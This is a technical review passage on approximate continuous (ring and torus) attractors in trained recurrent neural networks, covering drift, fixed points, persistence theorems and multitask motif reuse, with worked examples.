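Every fixed point on a continuous attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly zero along the surface. Changing the weights usually shifts that eigenvalue, and nothing in the network brings it back to zero. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem.

In the two-unit line attractor from the first section, the units inhibit each other with weight −1 and have no connections to themselves. If the mutual weights become −0.9 and each unit also inhibits itself with weight −0.2, the eigenvalue along the line changes from 0 to −0.3. Every state then drifts to the middle, and the network loses the stored value. If the mutual weights instead become −1.2 and each unit excites itself with weight 0.1, the eigenvalue is +0.3. States then drift to the ends, and the network retains only which half of the line it started on. Ságodi and colleagues calculated that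 a small random change to the four weights leaves a single stable point three times out of four. Otherwise it leaves two stable points with a saddle between them.

They also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of the six-neuron ring that Noorman and colleagues designed. This broke the continuum into 2 to 12 fixed points. Scaling a given pattern of weight changes up or down did not change the number of fixed points over a range of sizes, so even a very small change can produce all of them.

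### A perturbed ring worked out

Suppose a small change to the weights makes the angle on a ring drift according to

dθ/dt = −ε sin(nθ)

As in the drifting ring used earlier to compare cut-offs for q, n stable fixed points alternate with n unstable ones. The unstable points lie halfway between the stable ones and are saddles, because they still attract states from off the ring. With n = 8, the stable points are 45° apart, so a state that starts right next to a saddle ends up almost 22.5° from where it began. This is the largest possible final error, and the average is half that.

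How fast the errors grow depends on ε. If ε is 0.001 radians per step, the state can't drift more than 0.256 radians (14.7°) in 256 steps, which is the length of one of the training tasks below. The actual errors are smaller because the drift slows down near the fixed points:

| Stable points (n) | Largest error after 256 steps | Largest final error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5° | 90° |
| 8 | 12.6° | 22.5° |
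| 32 | 5.5° | 5.6° |

The rings with 2 and 8 stable points perform about equally well in a test of 256 steps, but very differently if the memory has to last much longer.

A ring can also lose all its fixed points. If dθ/dt = 0.002 − 0.001 sin(8θ), the drift never reaches zero, so the ring becomes a limit cycle. Apart from borderline cases, the drift on a ring either has the same direction everywhere or changes direction at several places. In the second case, places where the drift converges alternate with places where it diverges, so there are as many stable points as saddles.

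### What survives a small change

Neil Fenichel's persistent manifold theorem, from the 1970s, explains why the ring survives although its continuum of fixed points doesn't. Ságodi and colleagues apply it to continuous attractors that are bounded and in one piece. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and a normally hyperbolic attractor, which for a continuous attractor means that states return to the surface at a rate that never falls below some positive minimum anywhere on it.

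If the change to the dynamics is small enough, the theorem guarantees a surface of the same shape close to the original one. The new surface still attracts nearby states, and a state on it stays on it unless the surface has an edge and the state leaves through it. The distance the surface moves and the speed of drift along it are both at most roughly proportional to the size of the change.

The ring from the first section, with dr/dt = r(1 − r²) and dθ/dt = 0, shows why. If a constant outward push of 0.01 is added, the state moves outwards until the pull back towards the ring balances the push at r = 1.005, so the ring becomes slightly larger. Nothing balances a push of 0.01 along the ring, so the state keeps drifting at that speed. This also explains why the sheet in Sussillo and Barak's network stayed roughly in place when they added noise to the weights.

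The theorem doesn't establish how small the change has to be for a particular network. It also needs extra conditions to apply to networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose dynamics aren't smooth because a ReLU's response has a sharp corner.

An unbounded plane also falls outside the theorem as stated. In the three-unit linear network from the first section, suppose the two eigenvalues of W that equal 1 increase to 1.01. Each state on the plane then drifts outwards at 1 per cent of its distance from the centre per unit of time, so the drift has no maximum speed. Ságodi and colleagues mention that mathematicians have extended the theory to unbounded surfaces, but they don't use the extension because they think the more technical tools it needs would obscure their main point. They also assume that limits such as energy supply keep neural activity bounded.

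### Drift speed as a measure of distance

If states drift along the surface at a speed of at most v, then after time t their average distance from where they started is at most vt. This bound on the memory error gives the 0.256 radians in the example above. It is useful only for short times, because an error on a ring can never exceed 180°.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse to the persistence theorem. If a bounded, attracting, normally hyperbolic surface has a maximum drift speed of v, a change of size at most v to the dynamics can turn it into an exact continuous attractor. To prove this, they subtract the drift at every point on the surface and let the correction fade with distance from the surface. For the perturbed ring, the correction is +ε sin(nθ).

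The maximum drift speed therefore measures how far a system's equations of motion are from those of a continuous attractor. It does not measure how far the weights would have to change, because the correction can be any function, and a network with a fixed number of units may have no weights that produce it.

### The networks and their tasks

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks:

- Angular integration lasts 256 steps. The network starts at a given angle, receives a smoothly varying turning speed and has to output the sine and cosine of the current angle at every step.
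- In the remembered-target task, the network sees a target on a circle, waits for between 50 and 400 steps and has to indicate the target's direction after a signal.

The trained networks were plain recurrent networks with three different activation functions, as well as LSTMs and GRUs. There were ten networks of each type at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units), except that the LSTMs had half as many units to keep the number of weights similar. All the networks had a linear readout.

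The networks were trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to their state at every step. The noise pushes the state in every direction, including off the ring, so a network can succeed only if it suppresses the displacements that would affect its output. This favours strongly attracting surfaces, which the theorem requires, so the results may not apply to networks trained without noise.

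Some networks didn't learn their task, so Ságodi and colleagues analysed errors only in networks whose squared error was below 1 per cent of the mean squared target. If all the error were in the angle, this threshold would correspond to a typical error of about 6°.

### Separating fast motion from slow

To find the ring in each network, Ságodi and colleagues used a method called fast-slow decomposition:

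1. Run 1,024 trials without noise, then let the network continue without input for 16 times the length of the task.
2. Keep the parts of each trajectory where the speed is below a thousandth of that trajectory's maximum.
3. Select the states whose outputs lie closest to the target circle and fit a smooth closed curve through them.
4. At 1,024 places along the curve, check which way the angle drifts. Places where the drift converges are stable points, and places where it diverges are saddles.
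5. Compute the Jacobian along the curve and check that one eigenvalue is much closer to zero than the others.

This method measures the drift along the whole ring, including the stretches between fixed points where the drift is fastest, whereas minimising q finds individual slow points. Its results can also be compared between networks with different numbers of fixed points.

A weakness of step 3 is that a closed curve is a loop whatever points it goes through, so the evidence for a ring has to come from how well the curve matches the network's dynamics. Ságodi and colleagues checked that long trajectories ended at the stable points they had found. But near some saddles the measured drift seemed to point off the curve, which they attribute to numerical error. In at least one network, the method failed to find the right curve.

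### Mostly stable points and saddles

The most common result was a ring of alternating stable points and saddles. The number of fixed points varied a lot, even between networks of the same type and size. LSTMs and GRUs formed the same kind of ring as the plain networks. In the two networks whose eigenvalues Ságodi and colleagues plotted, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero along the ring and was well separated from the second largest. A slightly perturbed continuous attractor should show this pattern, with a small positive eigenvalue near each saddle and a small negative one near each stable point.

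The errors also matched the theory. After 256 steps, the average error was below the limit set by the maximum drift speed in every network analysed. In the long run, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as in the perturbed ring, where the average final error is 90°/n. Two networks could have the same error at the end of the task but very different errors much later.

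The spacing of the fixed points also affects how much information about the angle the network preserves. Eight stable points that each attract an eighth of the circle preserve 3 bits. If one of them attracts half the circle and the other seven share the rest equally, they preserve only 2.4 bits. Ságodi and colleagues found that a measure of this kind predicted the average long-run error.

### A torus that stores one angle

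A few networks trained on remembered targets formed a slow torus instead of a ring. The state circles the tube quickly while drifting slowly along its length. Only the position along the tube stores the target, and the fast motion barely changes the output. The torus contains several stable limit cycles, which play the same role as the stable points on a ring.

Here is a simplified version with four state variables:

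(cos θ, sin θ, a cos φ, a sin φ), with dθ/dt = 0, dφ/dt = 0.5 and da/dt = a(1 − a²)

A linear readout takes the first two variables, so its output depends only on θ. The amplitude a settles at 1 while φ keeps turning, so each stored angle has its own limit cycle, and together these cycles form a torus. A search for slow points would miss the torus, because every state on it moves at speed 0.5, and would find only the circle of unstable fixed points at a = 0. The torus in the trained network also surrounds a repelling ring.

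Betti numbers of 1, 2, 1 therefore don't prove that a network stores two angles. They also complicate Ságodi and colleagues' statement that all solutions have a slow surface with the same topology as the task variable, because the torus has the topology of a circle only if one ignores motion that doesn't affect the readout. Their theory allows for this case by showing that a small change could turn the slow torus into one with a separate limit cycle for every angle.

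The paper doesn't report how many networks formed each structure, only which were "most common" and "less common". It describes the shape explicitly for only a representative set of networks.

### Evidence from other networks

A network trained to imitate a system with an exact ring of fixed points may not form an exact ring itself. In *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019), a GRU learned to imitate such a system but had only a finite number of fixed points.

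Marraffa and colleagues found an even coarser structure in a 256-unit network that remembers an angle as one of many tasks. They describe its supposed ring attractor as a loop with one stable point and one saddle, so without input almost every stored angle would eventually drift to the stable point. They model the drift with cubic polynomials, which allow at most four fixed points on a perfectly circular ring, so their method could miss a pattern with more fixed points.

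How exact the ring is also depends on the architecture. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, trained five networks per configuration on closely matching versions of the two tasks. On angular integration, the GRUs and LSTMs again formed mostly alternating stable points and saddles. Fewer than half of them had a reliable ring, compared with about 90 per cent of the networks with divisive normalisation. In those networks, inhibitory units divide the input to each excitatory unit by an amount that grows with the network's activity.

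The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn the task at all when targets had to be remembered. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards isolated stable points, but they also say special training tricks might help, so the problem could lie in the training. The networks with divisive normalisation learned the task, and nearly all their fixed points were "marginal", meaning the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue was within 0.001 of 1.

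The marginal label shows that displacements along the ring take at least about 1,000 steps to shrink or grow substantially, compared with 400 steps for the longest delay in the task. It doesn't prove that the ring is an exact continuum. In the perturbed ring with n = 8 and ε = 0.0001, the eigenvalues along the ring are about 0.9992 at the stable points and 1.0008 at the saddles, so all 16 fixed points would count as marginal.

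### Precision against robustness

A more exact ring isn't always a better memory. Gu and colleagues found that noise made the stored angle drift over very long runs in networks with divisive normalisation. A version with subtractive inhibition had more distinct stable points on the integration task, which pulled the state back after small disturbances and so limited the long-run error.

Suppose noise moves the angle by about 0.5° per step. After 10,000 steps, the typical error would be 50° on an exact ring and about 14° on the perturbed ring with eight stable points and ε = 0.001. Most of the error on the perturbed ring would come from the initial drift to the nearest stable point. The exact ring doesn't have this drift, so it would be more accurate over short delays if the noise were weak.

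Yad and Nabila found a different trade-off in their networks based on fly wiring. The networks were very precise, but changing all the weights by 2 per cent raised their error after 40 steps to between 21° and 51°. Training with several kinds of noise, including changes to the weights, made the networks more robust. Training at the highest noise level reduced the typical error with all the weights 5 per cent too weak from 67° to 22°, but raised the error with unaltered weights from 0.6° to 21°.

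These results make the theorem less reassuring in practice. A ring may survive a small change to the weights, but the change can still cause drift that is too fast for the task.

### A flawed continuum or a set of discrete memories?

The usual trained ring can be described as a flawed continuous attractor or as a set of discrete memories, and Ságodi and colleagues prefer the former. Their networks had widely varying numbers of fixed points, yet many performed well over the length of the task, and the drift speed limited their errors. The fixed points determined performance only in much longer runs.

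Marraffa and colleagues object to treating a continuum of fixed points as the real structure, because small changes would destroy it. They argue that an attracting circle that survives such changes must be either a limit cycle or a chain of fixed points joined by paths. Ságodi and colleagues describe the same kind of chain, so the two groups disagree more about terminology than about the dynamics.

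The time scale of the task can help decide which description is more useful. Near a stable point of the perturbed ring, the distance to that point shrinks with a time constant of 1/(nε). With ε = 0.001, that is 500 steps for 2 stable points, 125 for 8 and 31 for 32. In a task of 256 steps, the ring with 2 stable points still keeps most of the differences between nearby angles, so it works like a continuous memory. In the ring with 32, almost every angle has moved to the nearest stable point, so it works like a discrete one. The discrete memory is more accurate, so we can't tell them apart by good performance on the task.

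*A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* suggests that continuous attractors may be common in neural networks generally. It describes them in terms of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, but its evidence from trained classifiers is that their singular values fall into distinct levels. This is weak evidence for resting states, because singular values measure how much one application of a map stretches a displacement, while a memory depends on what happens after many applications. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (y, 0) has singular values of 1 and 0, but applying it twice sends every point to the origin.

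### Memory without a continuous attractor

A network could also store an angle without any slow surface. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* proposes using oscillations, and its argument starts from how networks learn. To learn from an event long ago, gradient descent has to calculate how a small change in the state then would affect the state now. Near an isolated stable point, this effect shrinks towards zero. With an eigenvalue of 0.99 per step, less than 2 per cent of it remains after 400 steps. A network with two stable points can therefore store one bit forever but get almost no learning signal about the distant past.

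On a continuous attractor, the effect of a nudge persists, but almost any change to the weights destroys the attractor. An attracting limit cycle also preserves the effect, and it survives small changes to the weights. If a nudge moves the state forwards along the cycle, the state stays ahead by the same amount of time. The same holds for the phases of several independent oscillations. The paper conjectures that only periodic and quasi-periodic attractors have both advantages. It also proposes a network that holds and updates a heading in this way, with a persistent bump of activity but no ring attractor.

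To store an angle θ₀ as a phase, a network could start an oscillation at φ = θ₀ and let it advance at a speed ω. After time t the phase is θ₀ + ωt, so reading out the angle requires a second oscillation that keeps track of ωt:

cos θ₀ = cos φ cos ωt + sin φ sin ωt

A change to the weights may alter ω. The oscillation itself is robust to this, but the stored angle becomes less accurate if the second oscillation doesn't change speed to match. A mismatch of 0.001 radians per step adds up to 0.256 radians after 256 steps, the same as the limit for the perturbed ring.

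The formula also multiplies the activities of the two oscillations, which a linear readout can't do. Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that their linear readout restricts the solutions their networks can find and that a memory based on oscillations may need a nonlinear one. Their theory shows that approximate rings exist near every exact ring attractor, but it doesn't rule out good solutions far from any continuous attractor. Training the same networks with a nonlinear readout would show how much of the preference for rings comes from the task and how much from the linear readout.

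## One ring reused across many tasks

The rings described so far mostly came from networks trained on a single task. Driscoll and colleagues trained one network on 15 tasks at once, so they could check whether it formed a separate memory for each task or reused one. They found that the network used one approximate ring attractor for several tasks that require remembering a direction.

### Fifteen tasks in one network

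The network receives 20 inputs:

- a fixation cue, which is 1 while the network has to wait and, in most tasks, drops to 0 when it has to respond
- two stimuli, each with a direction θ and a strength A, given as A sin θ and A cos θ
- 15 rule inputs, of which only the one for the current task is 1

The network has three outputs. One indicates whether the network is responding, and the other two give the sine and cosine of the response direction. A response is correct if it falls within 18° of the target.

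In the MemoryPro task, the network sees a stimulus, holds its direction for 0.2 to 1.6 seconds after it disappears, and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it has to respond in the opposite direction. DelayPro and DelayAnti are similar, but the stimulus stays on, so the network doesn't need to remember its direction. Other tasks require the network to pick the stronger of two stimuli or to judge whether two directions match.

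Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a trial and change abruptly between periods, so each period has its own set of fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues call the dynamics around such a set a "dynamical motif" when those dynamics carry out a particular computation, such as holding a direction or choosing between two categories.

### Following the ring from one task to another

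To find out whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues blended their inputs:

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for slow points at each step. Training did not include the intermediate inputs. If the points move smoothly from one task's positions to the other's, without appearing, vanishing or changing stability, the tasks share the motif.

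In a network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring persisted at every step. The tasks differed earlier, while the stimulus was on. Each stimulus produced two stable points with an unstable one between them, and the rule input shifted the unstable point so that the state went to a different stable point in each task. The state then moved to the place on the ring for the required response. A 40° stimulus in MemoryAnti should therefore bring the state to the same place as a 220° stimulus in MemoryPro. The ring stores the planned response, and the reversal that MemoryAnti requires happens before the delay begins.

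What a task requires the network to remember also affects the shape of the memory, even though every stimulus arrives in the same format:

| What the task requires during the delay | Shape of the memory |
|---|---|
| Which half of the circle the stimulus was in | Two stable points |
| A direction | Ring |
| A direction and a strength | Plane |

One of the paper's examples doesn't quite fit this pattern. In that example, a ring is shared by two tasks in which the network has to respond in the direction of the stronger of two successive stimuli. Between the stimuli, the network needs to remember both the direction and the strength of the first one, which should require a plane. The ring may come from the later delay, when only the chosen direction matters. It could also be a slice through a plane, because stimuli of equal strength would trace a circle on the plane.

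Sharing doesn't seem to result from a shortage of units, since networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) also found a ring during the MemoryPro task in a separately trained 15-task network, but they didn't test whether other tasks used it.

The blending test can't prove that two motifs are separate. If the fixed points change abruptly along the straight path between two inputs, a different path might still connect them smoothly.

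### Lesions and new tasks

Driscoll and colleagues also looked for the units that produce each motif. They measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in every period of every task, then grouped units with similar patterns. Silencing a group mainly harmed the tasks that used its motif. One group, for example, was needed only for tasks with a delayed response. Silencing it barely changed the fixed points while the stimulus was on, but during the response the ring no longer rotated into the directions that drive the output.

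The cut-off between groups is arbitrary, and the researchers sometimes had to silence two neighbouring groups together, including for the memory of direction. In networks whose units can also take negative values, the motifs don't line up with individual units, so silencing groups of units can't isolate them.

The most direct evidence that motifs are reusable comes from learning a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on tasks other than MemoryAnti, froze all the weights, and then trained only the rule input for MemoryAnti. In a 256-unit network, this means training 256 of about 72,000 parameters. A rule input adds a constant to each unit's total input, which can change the state's starting point and shift the fixed points without changing any connections.

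They trained five networks for each of four kinds of preparation:

| Earlier training | Learning MemoryAnti through its rule input |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Slower and more variable |
| None | Much slower, or failed |

The reversal from DelayAnti and the ring from MemoryPro were enough. Networks that had never learned the reversal developed a new fixed point for it but still reused the existing ring. The method worked less well for tasks with an unusual computation, such as responding only if two directions match exactly.

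### The ring depends on the fixation cue

Since the inputs determine the fixed points, changing an input can remove a ring. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, varied the fixation cue in a trained 15-task network while it performed MemoryPro. With the cue near 1, its value during the delay, the network had a ring of marginal fixed points that held the direction. With the cue at 0, its value during the response, every trajectory they plotted converged to a single stable point.

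A two-variable system shows how this can happen. Let c represent the combined effect of the inputs:

dr/dt = r[1 − c − (r² − 1)²]  and  dθ/dt = 0

| c | Resting states |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | A stable centre, a repelling ring at r = 0.71 and an attracting ring at r = 1.22 |
| 1 | A stable centre and one ring at r = 1, which attracts only from outside |
| 1.25 | A stable centre only |

With c = 0.75, the state can rest either at the centre or on the outer ring. Driscoll and colleagues found both kinds of resting state in their networks. Before the stimulus, the state stays at the centre. If the stimulus pushes it outwards past r = 0.71, it settles on the outer ring at the same angle once the stimulus ends. The inputs are identical before the stimulus and during the delay, but the state starts each period in a different place. If the fixation cue then raises c to 1.25, the ring disappears and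 the state returns to the centre.

Driscoll and colleagues found that the ring persists when the cue drops to 0. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, they blended the delay and response inputs in steps and found an approximate ring at each one. Over these steps, the ring rotated from directions that don't affect the output into directions that do. Versteeg and colleagues saw the same rotation in their 15-task network.

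The task also seems to require this, because the stimulus is still off during the response, so a network that falls to a single point loses the direction it has to report. A slow fall might reconcile the results. Just above c = 1 the ring no longer exists, but the state still takes about π/(2√(c − 1)) units of time to pass the place where the ring was. That is 16 units for c = 1.01 and 157 for c = 1.0001. A response lasts only 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, so a network could respond correctly before reaching the single point. Measuring how long the fall takes in Hazelden and Shea-Brown's network would test this.

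### A closed curve with two fixed points

Even when the ring is present, most points on it may not be fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues re-analysed a 256-unit multitask network of this kind with the inputs set to their MemoryPro delay values. Their method fits curved surfaces, called spectral submanifolds, in place of slow points. These surfaces extend into regions where the linear approximation fails.

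For example, take a system with one slow and one fast direction:

dx/dt = −x  and  dy/dt = −5y + x²

Near the origin, y decays five times as fast as x, so the state soon approaches a curve along the slow direction. If this curve is y = ax², a state on it must stay on it, so −2ax² must equal −5ax² + x², which gives a = ⅓. States also stay on other curves of the form y = x²/3 + C|x|⁵, which touch the slow direction at the origin but are less smooth there. The spectral submanifold is the smoothest curve, y = x²/3. Once the state has reached it, the single equation dx/dt = −x describes the motion.

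The method fails if the eigenvalues are related in certain ways. For example, if the fast eigenvalue were −2, exactly twice the slow one, the condition would become −2a = −2a + 1, which has no solution.

In the memory network, Marraffa and colleagues used simulated trajectories to fit the surface that extends from an unstable fixed point with two directions in which small disturbances grow. This reduced the network's 256 equations to two. The reduced model predicted trajectories with errors on the order of 0.1, apparently measured relative to the size of the motion.

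The loop described in the previous section, with its one stable point and one saddle, lies on this surface. It consists of those two points and two trajectories, called heteroclinic orbits, that run from the saddle to the stable point in opposite directions around the loop.

The network can perform the task well despite drifting towards the stable point, because the longest delay and response together last only 2.3 seconds. If it starts with the correct direction and drifts at no more than 7.8° per second, it stays within the 18° limit for that long. A single loop with two fixed points can therefore work as a ring attractor for about two seconds, but it can lose almost all of the stored information over a longer delay. If the drift follows dθ/dt = −ε sin θ with that maximum speed, a direction stored 90° from the stable point would be only 2° from it after 30 seconds.

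Marraffa and colleagues expect such chains to be common because, unlike a continuum of fixed points, they survive small changes to the weights. The loop persists because states return to it faster than they converge along it, as in the theorem that Ságodi and colleagues use. Its two fixed points and their connections also persist. This explains why a trained ring would usually be a chain, but not how many fixed points the chain should have. Marraffa and colleagues also suggest that all networks trained on short-term memory share this mechanism, but their one example doesn't support such a broad claim. The limit-cycle memories described earlier, for instance, don't fit it.

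Driscoll and colleagues saw a ring of fixed points partly because their cut-offs were loose. They accepted values of q from 10⁻¹⁵ up to 10⁻³ and chose the range case by case. At q = 10⁻³, the state can move by 0.045 in a single time step. Their blending test is therefore good evidence that tasks share a slow loop, but the true fixed points on the loop could move or change in number from one task to another, in which case the same direction would drift differently depending on the task.

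### How a ring could form during training

Vafidis and colleagues watched a ring develop during learning, but they had arranged its cells in a circle beforehand. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) tracked simpler memory surfaces that formed without a built-in layout. They trained networks to add two numbers marked within a longer sequence. Accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. In one 40-unit network, the slow points grew a second arm around training epoch 800 with no lasting improvement, then spread into a plane-like surface around epoch 2,500, when the loss fell sharply.

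To see what drives such a jump, they trained 100 networks whose recurrent weights had rank one. A single variable κ then describes each network's memory:

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) n · tanh(mκ + Cu + h)

where N is the number of units, m and n are the two vectors that make up the recurrent weights, C holds the input weights, u is the input and h is a constant. The network can hold a value of κ wherever the two terms on the right nearly cancel. Haputhanthri and colleagues measured the total length of the intervals where both the speed of κ and its slope were small.

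In the 97 networks that learned the task, this length rose sharply along with accuracy (average rank correlation 0.87). But about a fifth of the networks had only one fixed point the whole time it grew. They gained an approximate line attractor without a bifurcation (a qualitative change in the dynamics, such as the appearance of a new fixed point).

*A ghost mechanism* (2025) also attributes abrupt learning to ghosts, which are regions of slow dynamics that remain near where a stable and an unstable fixed point would merge and disappear. It reproduces abrupt learning in networks of rank one and two. The two-variable system above has a whole ring of ghosts when c is just above 1. By analogy, a network could start to benefit from a ring-shaped memory before it has any fixed points on the ring.

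Bifurcations can still make learning abrupt when they do occur. Hazelden and Shea-Brown studied how strongly a network's activity depends on its weights near a bifurcation. In the simplest case, x_(t+1) = (1 + μ)x_t, the derivative of x_t with respect to μ is

t(1 + μ)^(t−1) x₀

After 25 steps, the state's sensitivity to μ is 25x₀ at μ = 0, where the state neither grows nor decays, but only about 2x₀ at μ = −0.1. The same small change in μ therefore has over 12 times as much effect at the bifurcation (μ = 0) as at μ = −0.1, because earlier effects no longer fade.

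In a large network, this increase is concentrated in one or two directions, so training mainly pushes the activity along them. That can help one task but harm another. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained a network to produce both stable points and an oscillation. It learned the stable points around step 8,800, and its error on the oscillation rose at the same time.

They didn't follow a ring through training, however. They held the 15-task network's trained weights fixed and measured sensitivity to those weights as the fixation cue changed. For MemoryPro, sensitivity peaked in the same range where fixed points appeared or changed stability. This links high sensitivity to the ring's appearance as the input changes, rather than as the weights change.

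Haputhanthri and colleagues also tried to encourage slow surfaces directly, by adding a penalty for rapid changes in some units:

L = (λ/T) Σ_t Σ_i (x_i[t] − x_i[t−1])²

where λ is the strength of the penalty, T is the length of a trial and i runs over the chosen units, usually half the network. The penalty favours slow activity without specifying a line, a plane or a ring. It shortened the initial plateau on the addition task. On a task that required comparing two streams of pulses, 14 of 20 networks with strong initial connections learned with the penalty, and none of 20 learned without it. After the jump, though, a strong penalty often slowed further learning.

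These tasks involved numbers and choices rather than directions, so it isn't known whether the penalty would also help a ring form or reduce the drift around it. Researchers could save a 15-task network's weights at regular intervals during training and measure the drift in each copy. This would show whether the loop appears all at once or grows from a slow region, and whether the first task to use it determines where its stable points lie.

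## Networks that hold two angles at once

The activity of a network that stores two independent angles should form a torus. Researchers have found activity resembling a torus in networks that update both angles at the same time and in networks that store one angle and then another, but the two sets of experiments measured different things.

### The product of two circles

Each pair of angles (θ, φ) can be drawn as a point in a square, with θ along the bottom and φ up the side, both running from 0° to 360°. Because 0° and 360° are the same angle, the left edge contains the same pairs as the right, and the bottom edge the same pairs as the top. Joining the left edge to the right makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus.

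Four numbers are enough to display this surface without distortion:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ)

The first two coordinates determine θ and the last two determine φ, so each pair of angles has its own point. The squared distance between two points is 4 sin²(Δθ/2) + 4 sin²(Δφ/2), where Δθ and Δφ are the differences between their angles. An error of 10° in θ therefore moves the point the same distance at any θ and φ. On a doughnut in three dimensions, the circles around the outside are longer than those around the hole, so the same error would move the point a distance that depends on φ.

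A network whose linear readout outputs the sine and cosine of both angles at once also needs an embedding dimension of at least 4. These four functions are linearly independent, so no linear readout can produce them all from activity that lies in a three-dimensional flat space.

### Drift in two directions

Unlike on a ring, the drift of each angle on a torus can depend on both angles, which allows more patterns. Here are three, with ε small:

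| dθ/dt | dφ/dt | Where states end up | What remains of the stored pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ε sin 8θ | −ε sin 8φ | 64 stable points | Both angles, rounded to the nearest 45° |
| −ε sin 8θ | ε | 8 limit cycles | θ rounded to the nearest 45°, while φ keeps turning |
| −ε sin 2θ | ε[1.5(1 − cos θ) − sin φ] | One stable point and one limit cycle | Which half of the circle θ was in |

In the last example, a pair of angles drifts to the point (0°, 0°) if θ starts within 90° of zero. Otherwise, θ drifts to 180° and φ turns forever. Ságodi and colleagues note that fixed points and limit cycles can coexist like this on a two-dimensional attractor.

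Rounding two angles also takes more stable points than rounding one to the same accuracy. On a torus with N stable points in a square grid, each angle has only √N positions. The average final error is therefore 90°/√N per angle, compared with 90°/N on a ring, and the two errors add up to 180°/√N. With 64 points the sum is 22.5°, and halving it takes 256 points.

### Integrating two turning speeds

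Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on a double version of their angular integration task. The network receives two independent, smoothly varying turning speeds and must output the sine and cosine of both angles.

To find fixed points, they iterated until the solution changed by less than 10⁻⁴ between rounds, and they used a threshold of 10⁻² to decide whether two solutions were distinct. In an example network, the fixed points were scattered over a torus.

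These thresholds could affect the count. For example, if each round was one step of the network's own dynamics and the drift was −0.001 sin 8θ on a circle of radius 1, states approaching a stable point from opposite sides would each stop about 0.0125 short of it. They would be about 0.025 apart, and the search would count one stable point as two.

The memory errors followed the same pattern as on the ring. The sum of the two angular errors stayed within the limit set by the drift speed, defined for this task as the sum of the two angles' maximum speeds. Over longer times, how well a network remembered the angles depended on how many fixed points it had.

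The evidence for the torus itself is weaker, because the paper shows the surface for only one network. It also plots that network's fixed points with one angle along each axis, but any states that decode to pairs of angles can be plotted this way, so the plot alone doesn't establish that the slow states form a complete torus. Betti numbers, or two eigenvalues near zero at points all over the surface, would be stronger evidence. The error measurements describe how fast the angles drift and are only weak evidence of the surface's shape.

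Gu and colleagues repeated the task with five networks per configuration. They let the networks run without input for 32 times the length of a trial, divided the possible pairs of decoded angles into a 32 × 32 grid, and kept the slowest state in each square. The GRUs and LSTMs had mostly stable fixed points. The networks with divisive normalisation made smaller errors and had mostly limit cycles, some of uncertain stability.

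Like the map, this grid selects states by their decoded angles, so it has the same weakness. Its squares are 11.25° wide, compared with 1.4° for the bins on a single ring, so it could also miss fine structure. Still, the results suggest that networks with quite different patterns of drift can integrate two angles well. A limit cycle need not harm performance if the decoded angles barely move during the 256 steps of a trial.

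### Storing one line, then another

In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) studied a task in which a network of 100 units receives the orientation of one line and, after a delay, the orientation of a second. After another delay, the network outputs both orientations. Both delays vary in length. The same 32 input units, each tuned to a particular orientation, encode both lines.

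A line looks the same after a 180° turn, so the outputs are the sine and cosine of twice each orientation, which repeat every 180°.

During the first delay, the activity settled on a ring. Two principal components explained 92 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio was about 2. During the second delay, the participation ratio rose to about 4. Three components explained 74 per cent of the variance and four explained 93 per cent. For a flat torus made of two equal circles, these figures would be 75 and 100 per cent.

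In a three-dimensional projection, the network's activity at first looked like a doughnut, with one orientation varying around the tube and the other around the central hole. Later in the trial, the two orientations had swapped places. A doughnut confined to three dimensions would have to pass through itself to make this swap. At some moment, two different pairs of orientations would then share a state, and the network's activity would no longer distinguish them. Cueva and colleagues concluded that the surface needs a fourth dimension.

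They tested whether the torus was flat by holding one orientation fixed and varying the other, which traces a loop, and finding the plane that best fits each loop. On a flat torus, the loops traced by varying one orientation lie in parallel planes, which are perpendicular to the planes of the loops traced by varying the other. The trained network came close to this pattern, which emerged gradually during training. Persistent homology can't distinguish a flat torus from a doughnut, because both have the same Betti numbers.

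The geometry changed when the network was trained with noise and also had to report whether the second line was clockwise from the first. The planes for the two orientations were still nearly perpendicular, but those for different values of the same orientation were no longer parallel. Cueva and colleagues argue that a linear readout can separate the two answers on a flat torus, but this can't be true of the whole surface. Turning both lines by 90° reverses the sign of all four coordinates without changing which line is clockwise from the other. A correct linear readout would therefore have to give the same answer at opposite points, which it can't do for both clockwise and anticlockwise pairs. One would expect a network that learned this version of the task to distort the torus or use extra dimensions.

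### How the first line might survive the second

The second line arrives through the same input weights as the first, so it could overwrite the memory of the first. Suppose the network stores a line at 30° on a ring, and a second line at 75° pushes the state towards its own position, half as strongly as the memory holds it. Because the ring uses doubled angles, the push is at right angles to the stored direction and turns it by about 27° on the ring. The remembered line would turn by half that, to about 43°.

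In the trained network, most units responded to only one of the two lines at any given time, but many changed their tuning between the delays. A unit that represented the first line during the first delay didn't always do so during the second.

The weights stayed fixed, so Cueva and colleagues regrouped the units by their tuning in each delay and looked at the average connections between the groups:

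| Connections | First delay | Second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Among units tuned to the first line | Ring pattern | Ring pattern |
| Among units tuned to the second line | None tuned yet | Ring pattern |
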